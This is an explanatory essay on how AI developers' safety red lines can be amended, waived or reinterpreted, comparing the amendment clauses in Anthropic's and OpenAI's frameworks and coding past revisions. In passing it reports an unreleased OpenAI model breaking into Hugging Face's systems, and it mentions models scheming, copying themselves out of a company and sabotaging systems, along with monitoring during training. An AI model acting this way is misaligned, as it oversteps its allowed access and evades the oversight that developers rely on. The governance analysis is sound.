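# How AI developers can make their safety red lines harder to change, and whether it protects anyone

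## What a red line is and the ways a company can get out of one

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first one in September 2023. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the nonprofit evaluator that first proposed such frameworks. The frameworks have different names and vary a good deal, but most have the two parts described in Pistillo's *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (2025). First, the developer says in advance at what point it would be too dangerous to go on without extra protection, usually a level of capability. Second, it commits to adding the protection when a model reaches that point, or to stopping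 if the protection looks inadequate.

A red line is a stated condition under which a developer says it will not train, deploy or continue without specified safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one for cyberattacks. It applies if a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also applies if the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a goal. If a model reaches this level, which OpenAI calls "Critical", the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, and provisions for updating the policy in all twelve.

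OpenAI's cyber line stayed hypothetical for about sixteen months. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, the first model the company had put at that level. In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

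Astra triggered the red line and work did stop, but it is harder to say how much of the stopping the red line caused. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for slowing down, including a two-week pause in some training. OpenAI itself wrote the limit, concluded that Astra had crossed it, and decided what would be enough to continue.

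### The commitment problem

When OpenAI published that framework in April 2025, it had no model at the Critical level, so promising to halt didn't require it to hold anything back. By August 2026, keeping that promise meant delaying its next flagship. This is the commitment problem. A company sets a limit when crossing it is not yet profitable, and the same company decides whether to keep the limit once crossing it is. The limit will last only if the company would lose more by dropping it than it would gain by crossing it, or if someone else gets to decide.

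The usual way to think about this comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore him if he begs for release. Many writers apply the story to countries, treating a constitution as a society's way of tying itself to the mast. Elster (2009), in *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes an early version from Spinoza, who pointed out that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods but still gave them no power to repeal established laws.

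In another chapter of the same book, *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), Elster goes through the reasons a person might have for self-binding, including passion, a change in preferences, and time-inconsistency, where the plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best when the moment comes. People protect themselves by removing an option, making it more expensive, or delaying access to it. Rules for AI developers can use any of these methods.

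Elster's earlier work emphasized the parallel between how people and societies bind themselves, but he later came to doubt it. Ulysses is tied to a mast, and his crew cannot hear him ask to be released. A society has nobody outside itself to hold it to a rule, so it can usually undo the rules it makes. If the same assembly can vote for a rule on Monday and against it on Friday, the rule does little more than record what the assembly wanted on Monday.

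A company is better placed than a country to bind itself, because courts, shareholders, customers and legislatures outside it can hold it to its promises. A company that really wants an outside enforcer can find one, but most published red lines have none. The people who draft a framework may also have left by the time it constrains the company, so a promise that looks like self-binding may be an attempt to bind successors who never made it.

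### Four exits

A hypothetical developer has promised not to release any model that scores above a set mark on a bioweapons test until an outside laboratory has checked its safeguards. It now has such a model, and the laboratory needs three more months. The company can get out of its promise in four ways.

- Amendment: the board votes to strike out the words "outside laboratory" and publishes the new text.
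- Waiver: the chief executive lets this one model go out unchecked because a rival is about to launch, and leaves the text alone.
- Reinterpretation: the company's lawyers conclude that a "preview" for 50,000 paying customers is not a release.
- Open breach: the company releases the model unchecked and admits that its rule forbade this.

Real cases are messier, and one exit can lead to another. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy, and the October 2024 entry includes a review of its own compliance. It had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, which was a minor breach. It had also replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy, although on one reading of an ambiguous clause it needed to. That is at least close to reinterpretation. Anthropic then amended the policy to clear up the ambiguity and lengthen the testing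 interval to six months. It judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk, but the late tests would have been well within the new deadline.

Some frameworks include a waiver. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own required safeguards in that area. It must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and assess that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. These conditions are substantive, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

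An amendment rule makes it harder to change a red line's text, but not to waive, reinterpret or breach it. A required vote or notice period applies only when somebody proposes to change the words, and those other ways out leave the words as they are. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board must approve any change to the text, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects most of the directors. Judgment calls on "policy interpretation and application" belong to one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic could require a unanimous board for every amendment and the officer's power to interpret the policy would be unchanged. If anything, the officer would come under more pressure, since the other ways out look more attractive when amendment is difficult.

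Vague wording makes a red line easier to reinterpret. Pistillo collects complaints from other researchers that developers define their thresholds so loosely that reasonable people could disagree about whether a model has crossed one. His example is the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's first framework. The cyber red line in the 2025 version is tighter, but it leaves unclear how many systems count as "many". The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, which could literally mean until someone has written the standard down, even if nothing has been built to meet it. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so the stricter reading, that the safeguards must exist before the halt ends, is probably right, but a company in a hurry could argue for the looser one.

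### Entrenchment, and where a rule can sit

Entrenchment is any arrangement that makes a rule harder to change than the same body's ordinary decisions. If a board can adopt and drop a red line by simple majority, the red line is not entrenched, even if the board announced it as a serious commitment.

People who ask for entrenchment may want to delay a change or to block it. Requiring a company to give sixty days' notice before it loosens a rule (that is, before it permits something the old text forbade or removes a required safeguard) delays the change, but the company can still make it once the sixty days have passed. Blocking a change requires giving some person or body the power to refuse it for good.

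A delay works well against temporary impulses, as with Ulysses, who only had to stay tied up until his ship was out of earshot of the Sirens. Commercial pressure does not fade like that, and a company that wants to drop a safeguard will very likely still want to after a 60-day wait. In that case, the delay gives other people time to find out and object. Giving a body the power to block changes can protect a safeguard against years of pressure, but that body can just as firmly block a correction that everyone else thinks is overdue.

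How hard a rule is to change depends first of all on where it sits.

| Where the rule sits | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Internal policy | Whoever adopted it, usually the executives or the board |
| Board resolution | The board, by a later vote, including a board with new members |
| Company charter | Usually the board and the shareholders together, plus anyone else whose consent the charter requires |
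| Trust | Whoever has that power under the trust's own terms, and sometimes a court |
| Contract | The parties, by agreement; the other side can also choose not to enforce it |
| Statute | The legislature |

Most published safety frameworks are internal policies. Further down the table, the company has less say over the text, but it usually still has some. It can negotiate with the other party to a contract or lobby a legislature.

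A statute can also leave the wording to the company. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. This makes breaching the framework a legal matter, but the duty to comply does not by itself stop the developer from writing a weaker one. The duty also may not cover every document a company calls its safety policy. Anthropic treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with statutory requirements in separate compliance documents.

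### Excuses and mistakes

One argument for making red lines hard to revise is that a company tempted to move one will usually have good reasons to offer. It might say that the test was flawed, that a rival is less careful, or that the threshold was set for an older generation of models. Some of these claims will be true, but a company that stands to earn a great deal by believing them is badly placed to judge which. OpenAI used to say it would not release any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI updated the document in April 2025 and would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. That may have been the right decision, but OpenAI could make it without anyone else's agreement.

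Easy revision also weakens a red line inside the company. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it described the original as a "forcing function", meaning that staff had to treat safeguards as requirements for a launch. It says the policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons requests. That effect presumably depends on engineers believing that the requirement will stay in place if they miss it. Anthropic seems aware of the problem, since it now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and promises to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious merely because it has failed to reach them.

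The opposite worry is that making red lines hard to revise keeps mistakes in place as the science advances. The best evidence for this, too, comes from developers' experience. Anthropic found its preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also concluded that some of the protections it had outlined for later models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. A company that could not revise such a policy would have to choose between keeping a requirement it could not meet and breaching it.

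Frozen rules can also be too lax. Pistillo notes that within about a year of OpenAI's first framework, its models were showing dangerous capabilities the document did not cover, including scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. A ban on any change to the text, even to tighten it, would have kept OpenAI from closing that gap.

Constitutional lawyers raise a further objection. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people today, and why a minority should be able to prevent amendments. This objection is much weaker against a company, because directors choose to take the job and can read the rules first, and a firm doesn't have the kind of right to govern itself that a people has. The objection from error applies to companies largely unchanged.

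Pelc (2026) writes in *Ulysses Unbound* that he likes to ask his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him to the mast or the one who later begs to be released. Homer's crew could tell because they knew what the Sirens did to people. Outsiders often can't tell whether an AI developer that wants to loosen a red line has been tempted or has learned something, because it would give much the same reasons in both cases. For example, Anthropic said it lengthened its testing interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, which is a sensible reason but also the one a company would give if it had simply found the deadline inconvenient.

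## Finding out who can change a framework today, developer by developer

Since outsiders often can't tell a good reason for loosening a red line from an excuse, it matters whom a company's managers have to persuade before they can change the text. Readers can find this in the framework's amendment clause, which tends to be short and easy to miss. Anthropic's is the last of eight governance measures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has two documents to check. The Preparedness Framework, which contains the cyber red line, has a three-sentence paragraph on updates in an appendix. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a section on "change management". When OpenAI (2026) announced this newer document in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

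### Seven questions for an amendment clause

1. Who approves a change? The words to look for are "approved by" or "final decision". Some clauses also limit who may propose a change, and those people can keep an amendment from ever reaching a vote.
2. Who is only consulted or informed? "In consultation with", "presented to" and "for oversight" give a body a chance to comment, but not to block anything.
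3. Does the public learn of a change before or after it takes effect, and how long before?
4. Does anyone outside the company have to review the change? Outside testing of models is a different thing and doesn't count.
5. Does the clause set a vote threshold, such as two thirds of the directors?
6. Is it harder to loosen the framework than to tighten it?
7. Must the company publish a changelog, and must it give reasons? A changelog at the back of the current version shows that the company kept one this time, which is weaker than a promise to keep one next time.

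Most clauses leave some of these questions open. Where a framework is silent, the framework itself creates no obligation that an employee, journalist or regulator could point to. But a company that hasn't promised notice may still give it, and a board might have a vote threshold in its bylaws even if the framework sets none.

Reading the framework itself is worthwhile because frameworks change often and small differences in wording matter. Someone using an early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, would look for OpenAI's clause in a "Beta" that OpenAI replaced in April 2025. The date on a company's web page can also mislead. Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2, 2026, but the current version listed there is 3.4, in effect since July 8.

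OpenAI's position is less settled. Constantin (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's post on Astra still linked to the April 2025 version. The clause in the table comes from that version, and any rewrite published since then could have changed it.

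| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Silent | The Safety Advisory Group, five named officers, or executive leadership |
| Who approves it | The board | The CEO or the CEO's designate; the board may reverse the decision | Silent |
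| Who is only consulted or informed | The Long-Term Benefit Trust ("in consultation with") | The Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation | Two board-level bodies, which see material updates "for oversight" |
| When the public finds out | "Prior to or on" the effective date | Silent | Within 30 days of a material update |
| Outside review of the change | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Vote threshold | Silent | Silent | Silent |
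| Stricter rule for loosening | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Changelog | Required | Silent, though this version includes one | Required for material updates, with reasons |

### Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, which must then be "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT", the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If a proposal has to come from both of them, the officer could stall an amendment by refusing to join in. That safeguard would be fragile, because the officer is a member of staff and the policy gives the post no fixed term or protection against dismissal. The requirement could also make the policy harder to tighten, since a director who wanted stricter rules would need these two people to propose them, though in practice a determined board could probably tell them to.

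The board must consult the trust on amendments but doesn't need its consent. The best evidence for this reading is the wording of the trust's other powers in the same document. Anthropic must "obtain the approval of the LTBT" before choosing an outside reviewer for one of its risk reports. If its case for going ahead with a model relies heavily on other developers' models already posing similar risks, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic's drafters clearly knew how to give the trust a veto, and they did not give it one over amendments. The board has to hear the trustees' objections to a change but can then adopt it anyway. The policy sets no minimum time for the consultation and doesn't require the board to answer the objections or publish them.

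When Anthropic launched the policy in September 2023, it announced that the board would have to approve changes after consulting the trust. The 2026 clause divides the roles in the same way. The changelog mentions no period in which the trust had a larger role, but two entries are too general to rule one out. The October 2024 entry refers to "new procedures related to internal governance", and the February 2026 entry only calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic keeps the old versions on its website, where readers can check the exact wording for a given year.

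Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic "has always had the ability to revise the RSP". He acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that it was binding itself not to. The clause supports his account, since it requires the board to do little more than hear the trustees' views before rewriting the policy.

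The trust did gain real powers over the outside review of risk reports, but those rules are separate from the amendment rule. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, setting out how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it believes it should carry on. Version 3.2, in April 2026, let the trust request an outside review of a report and approve the choice of reviewers, and guaranteed it regular briefings. The reviewers get the report with very few redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They judge whether the reasoning holds up and whether Anthropic was justified in what it withheld from the public. They have no role when Anthropic changes the policy itself.

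Those powers are also only as secure as the policy that contains them. The board could vote to take away the trust's say over reviewers, and on that vote, too, the trust would have only a right to be heard. (The trust's power to elect directors gives it influence of another kind.)

How much the clause covers also matters. Anthropic sets out its safety goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is "subject to change", and the policy doesn't require the board to approve new goals. The protections described in a risk report can also change between reports. Anthropic promises either to keep to the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report, which may be months away. It also says it should try hard to avoid lasting changes that significantly raise the risk. Still, if a safeguard appears only in a risk report, Anthropic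 can drop it without an amendment, a board vote or advance notice.

Developers can have good reasons to keep detail out of the policy. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to pre-approve. But the board's approval of the policy controls less as more of the detail is kept elsewhere.

Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its framework "prior to or on its effective date", so it can comply by posting the text the day it takes effect. This appears to be its usual practice, since the log on its policy page dates the announcements of all six versions from 2.1 to 3.3 to the day each took effect. Outside comments therefore tend to arrive after a version is already in force. After version 3.0 came out in February 2026, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic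 clarified them in version 3.1 about five weeks later.

The changelog is a firmer commitment, since Anthropic must record how each version differs from the one before. It also posts marked-up comparisons for most of its smaller revisions. As of May 2026, it listed none for the two large rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0, so readers have to compare the old and new texts themselves to see exactly what changed.

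About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. If the board amended the policy without consulting the trust, the reviewer might catch this, but only afterward. The reviewer is not meant to judge whether an amendment was a good idea.

### OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews any proposed change to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through "the standard decision-making process". The paragraph on updates doesn't name the person who decides, but under that process, described earlier on the same page, the CEO or someone the CEO designates makes all final decisions and can do so without the advisory group. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The CEO or the designate also appoints the group's chair and members, who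 serve one-year terms.

OpenAI's board comes in after a decision has been made. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board "may reverse a decision" or order a different course. A power to reverse is weaker than a requirement to approve, because it depends on the board acting. Suppose executives at Anthropic and OpenAI want to drop a promise of outside testing, and both boards are too busy with a share sale to look at it for two months. Anthropic's promise would stay in force for those two months, while OpenAI's change could take effect at once and would last unless the board stepped in. OpenAI's framework gives the committee "visibility into processes", but it includes no specific duty to warn the board before a change.

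OpenAI's red lines are not entrenched, because the CEO can rewrite the framework by the same procedure that applies to a product launch. Anthropic's policy is entrenched against its executives. They normally approve risk reports themselves and tell the board and the trust afterwards, but they cannot change the policy without the board. The policy is barely entrenched against the board, whose only extra step in changing it is to consult the trust.

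OpenAI does not promise in its Preparedness Framework to announce or log changes to it. The April 2025 version includes a twelve-item change log, so readers may reasonably expect another. OpenAI has committed to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it.

Other wording in the document commits OpenAI to even less. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. When Astra reached that level, the company was apparently still using the 2025 text. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation, but it meant that the company was applying its most serious red line for the first time under a document it had expected to update by then.

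The Frontier Governance Framework covers changes in more detail but doesn't identify who approves them. Under the heading "Update and approval process", OpenAI lists who may propose an update, including the general counsel and the chief information security officer, and puts its legal department in charge of the process. The approver could be the CEO, as under the Preparedness Framework, or the legal department, since it determines which updates the framework needs.

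Material updates go "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that handles compliance in the European Union. OpenAI doesn't specify whether they see an update before it takes effect. It promises to publish the changes and its justifications within 30 days of the update, which is more than the Preparedness Framework offers. A loosened rule could still be in effect for a month before anyone outside can read the explanation. The promise also covers only "material" updates, a word the document doesn't define, so OpenAI will probably decide what counts.

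Another problem is that OpenAI has promised a public changelog for the Frontier Governance Framework but not for the Preparedness Framework, the only one of the two that tells it to halt development at the highest level of cyber capability. Both documents describe that level in almost the same words. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but development does not stop automatically, and OpenAI may approve continuing it where the risk is acceptable.

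OpenAI may also have important rules that appear in neither document. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company had made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on its more capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. This requirement tightens OpenAI's safeguards, but if it exists only as an announcement or an internal instruction, neither amendment clause protects it, and OpenAI could drop it more easily than anything in the frameworks.

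### The other five developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, have also published frameworks, but they are not in the table. Each framework very likely has a clause on updates, since every framework in METR's 2025 survey provided for them.

The titles to look for, according to the early copy of METR's index, are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Microsoft's has the same name as OpenAI's newer document, so a quick search can turn up the wrong company's document. xAI's was still a draft when METR listed it, so it is especially important to check what the company has adopted since. Each company's site should show which version is in force. A reader should also check there for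 a second document written for regulators, like OpenAI's, because its amendment rule may differ.

### What is missing at Anthropic and OpenAI

None of the three texts in the table requires a supermajority, a minimum period of public notice before a change takes effect, or an outside review of the change. None lets anyone outside the company's management and boards block an amendment. Anthropic's trust comes closest, but it has only a right to be consulted. These texts cover only two companies, so they don't show whether any of the other five developers has adopted one of these mechanisms.

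None of the three developers makes loosening a framework harder than tightening it. At Anthropic, the same clause governed versions 3.2 and 3.4. Version 3.2 gave the trust new powers. Version 3.4 guarantees fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, whereas the old text promised them to all staff with regular clearance. The second change reduced internal scrutiny, yet it needed no more votes, notice or explanation than the first. It may well have been sensible, since Anthropic wanted to keep highly sensitive information to fewer people as it grew.

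Anthropic does treat loosening differently from tightening in some of its substantive commitments. It warns that the details of its current protections against chemical and biological weapons may change, but promises to maintain "equally or more robust measures over time". But the board can remove that promise in the same way as any other part of the policy.

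## Checking what past revisions changed

An amendment clause shows who may change a framework. To see how a company has used that power, a reader has to compare the old and new texts and record the same facts about each change, which social scientists call coding. The table shows the result for one footnote that Anthropic amended in May 2025.

The footnote is part of Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the third level is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons such as pathogens. The standard lists the kinds of attackers that Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

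| What to record | Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| Old words | Only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" are explicitly outside the standard |
| New words | All "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" are outside it |
| Direction | Loosened |
| Date against model release | May 14, 2025, eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
| Reason given | The main danger is misuse by many users, and few employees could steal a model |
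| Who approved it | The board, after consulting the trust, under the policy's own rule; the changelog records no vote |
| Notice | Announced the day it took effect |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) removed sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, defining them as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to copy a model, and the change came about a week before Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic argues that amateurs seeking a weapon are more likely to get help by tricking a public model's filters than from a stolen copy, which is reasonable as far as it goes. The timing doesn't show whether that was the real motive, because a company about to apply a standard for the first time has the most to gain from an easier one but is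 also just finding out what the standard involves.

Most of the table is simple to fill in, but three of the entries can go wrong.

Readers should take the old wording from the old document, because a company's summary of the changes may leave things out. In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. This change is in the policy's changelog, but the summary on Anthropic's website mentions only the weaker promise that replaced the old one, which is that the company will reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

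Anyone comparing versions has to label each change separately as loosening or tightening, since most new versions do some of both. Some changes need a third label because they only clarify the text or could be read either way.

It is more useful to compare an amendment's date with the release of the first model the changed rule would have applied to than with just any release, because developers now release models so often that almost any amendment falls within a few weeks of some release.

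### Anthropic's first rewrite

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, is best known for lengthening the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. By the definitions used here, five of the eleven entries in its changelog loosen the policy. In the original version, a model able to copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically. Version 2.0 turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing, because Anthropic no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered called for ASL-3. Anthropic also stopped promising to protect its less capable models from distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on those models' outputs.

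Three changes made Anthropic's policy stricter. The company added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research, began writing formal reports on capabilities and safeguards, and gave the Responsible Scaling Officer more duties.

The compliance review that Anthropic published with this version listed four shortfalls, including the late tests and the replaced placeholder tasks. A third was that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish a safety margin that the policy required, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic replaced the fixed margin with a requirement to make informal estimates, saying that nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence. So three of the four shortfalls led Anthropic to change the rule it had failed, or arguably failed, to meet. The fourth, weak prompting techniques in some tests, led only to better tracking.

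Outside readers found changes that the changelog doesn't list. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic's comparison of the two texts, the original policy covered "containment", including the risk that a model might copy itself out of the company, while the new one covered only security against theft. Anthropic also widened an escape clause that let it relax its own limits, which matters for what happened to the policy sixteen months later.

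### Version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 spelled out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker interim measures, provided these gave the same level of assurance.
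2. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and substitute a weaker one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
3. Anthropic would monitor any new model in training. If it became as capable as the one that needed the safeguards, Anthropic would "pause training" until the security standard was in place.

The old text also put the burden of proof on Anthropic. If the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

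These instructions were precise only for ASL-3, which Anthropic put into effect in May 2025 without having to stop. For more dangerous models, Anthropic promised in the policy to describe the necessary safeguards before training or deploying any that reached the threshold, but it never fully defined them.

The promise also had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0 onward, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was passing or about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and was seriously endangering the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government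 to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the pause promise. It divides the old commitments into plans Anthropic intends to carry out whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The plans include keeping the ASL-3 protections, publishing regular risk reports and working toward a public list of safety goals. The recommendations now include protection against theft by the most capable states and a "strong argument" that a model able to automate AI research will not lead to catastrophe. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, when it has a clear lead or when all its closest competitors have strong safeguards.

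Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with less demanding ones and raises them if rivals do, or if it is well ahead.

#### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot control the total risk. If Anthropic stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it changed the rule in anticipation of a conflict instead of using the old exception, which had been written for much the same conflict.

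In its announcement, Anthropic added that its ambiguous test results had weakened its case for asking others to act. It also said that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped and that the political climate had turned against regulation. To show how hard some of the later safeguards would be to achieve, Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels in a way that it could easily meet, but decided this would go against the spirit of the policy.

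Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason, which was that a threshold that could force a company to stop creates "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, 2026). He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure.

Events that month show how the pressure could arise. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to document a case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy abolished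 both the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic was hardly avoiding the work, since it had already published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 that covered much of the same material, but the change meant that no later model would trigger the requirement.

#### What else changed

A reader who looked only for the pause promise would miss several smaller loosenings:

- Anthropic used to have to publish a new version "before any changes take effect". It may now publish on the same day. Anthropic dates both the announcement of version 3.0 and its start to February 24, so it complied with the old rule only if the text went up earlier that day.
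- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer used to have to tell the board and the trust of a decision to deploy before going ahead. They now share it promptly after approving a risk report.
- The promise to notify a US government body when a model needs more than basic safeguards is gone, and so is a promise to run exercises for emergencies, including a pause in training.
- Nuclear and radiological weapons are no longer among the risks covered. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the new text.

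The new version was also stricter in some ways. It added the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems might sabotage them, for example by influencing how its successors are trained. Its risk reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and an outside party must review any report that covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if it could do so at similar cost. It also made the ASL-3 protections unconditional, when the old exception had technically applied to them.

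#### Was the pause worth keeping?

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later accepted it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and really pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and explain why. They preferred the last option because relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They also welcomed the risk reports, since no other developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

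They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and a report that finds the risk too high but defends the release anyway will not have the same effect. Anthropic would also still set its own goals and judge its own progress. Some people had lost trust in the company's promises, and other developers might copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

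Their overall verdict depends heavily on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. This is hard to check because Anthropic never reached a point where the old policy required an expensive stop. OpenAI's partial halt over Astra six months later suggests that a leading developer can stop some work, at least briefly, when its framework requires it.

Gallagher, drawing on the Midas Project's tracking of companies' safety policies, is more critical. Shortly before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed document to comply with it. That document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where Anthropic could drop them without breaking that law. Gallagher agrees with Anthropic that the old policy failed because it applied to only one company, but concludes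 that companies should not be writing the standards at all. Williams and Freund partly agree, arguing that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in the next five months. The policy's most important threshold, for models that can automate AI research, changed twice. Version 3.0 set it at the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or only doubling researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified the former.

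Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two tests for whether the line has been crossed. The first is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is met if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. It would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but something else kept overall progress level, because Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration. This exclusion narrows one possible reading of the earlier text, but the first test may catch a model that the earlier wording would have missed, so it is unclear whether the revision made the line easier or harder to cross.

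The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, which Anthropic revised in version 3.3, is just as hard to code. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording is stricter about damage, since damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough. But the model must now be able to replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, which is probably a higher bar than significant help.

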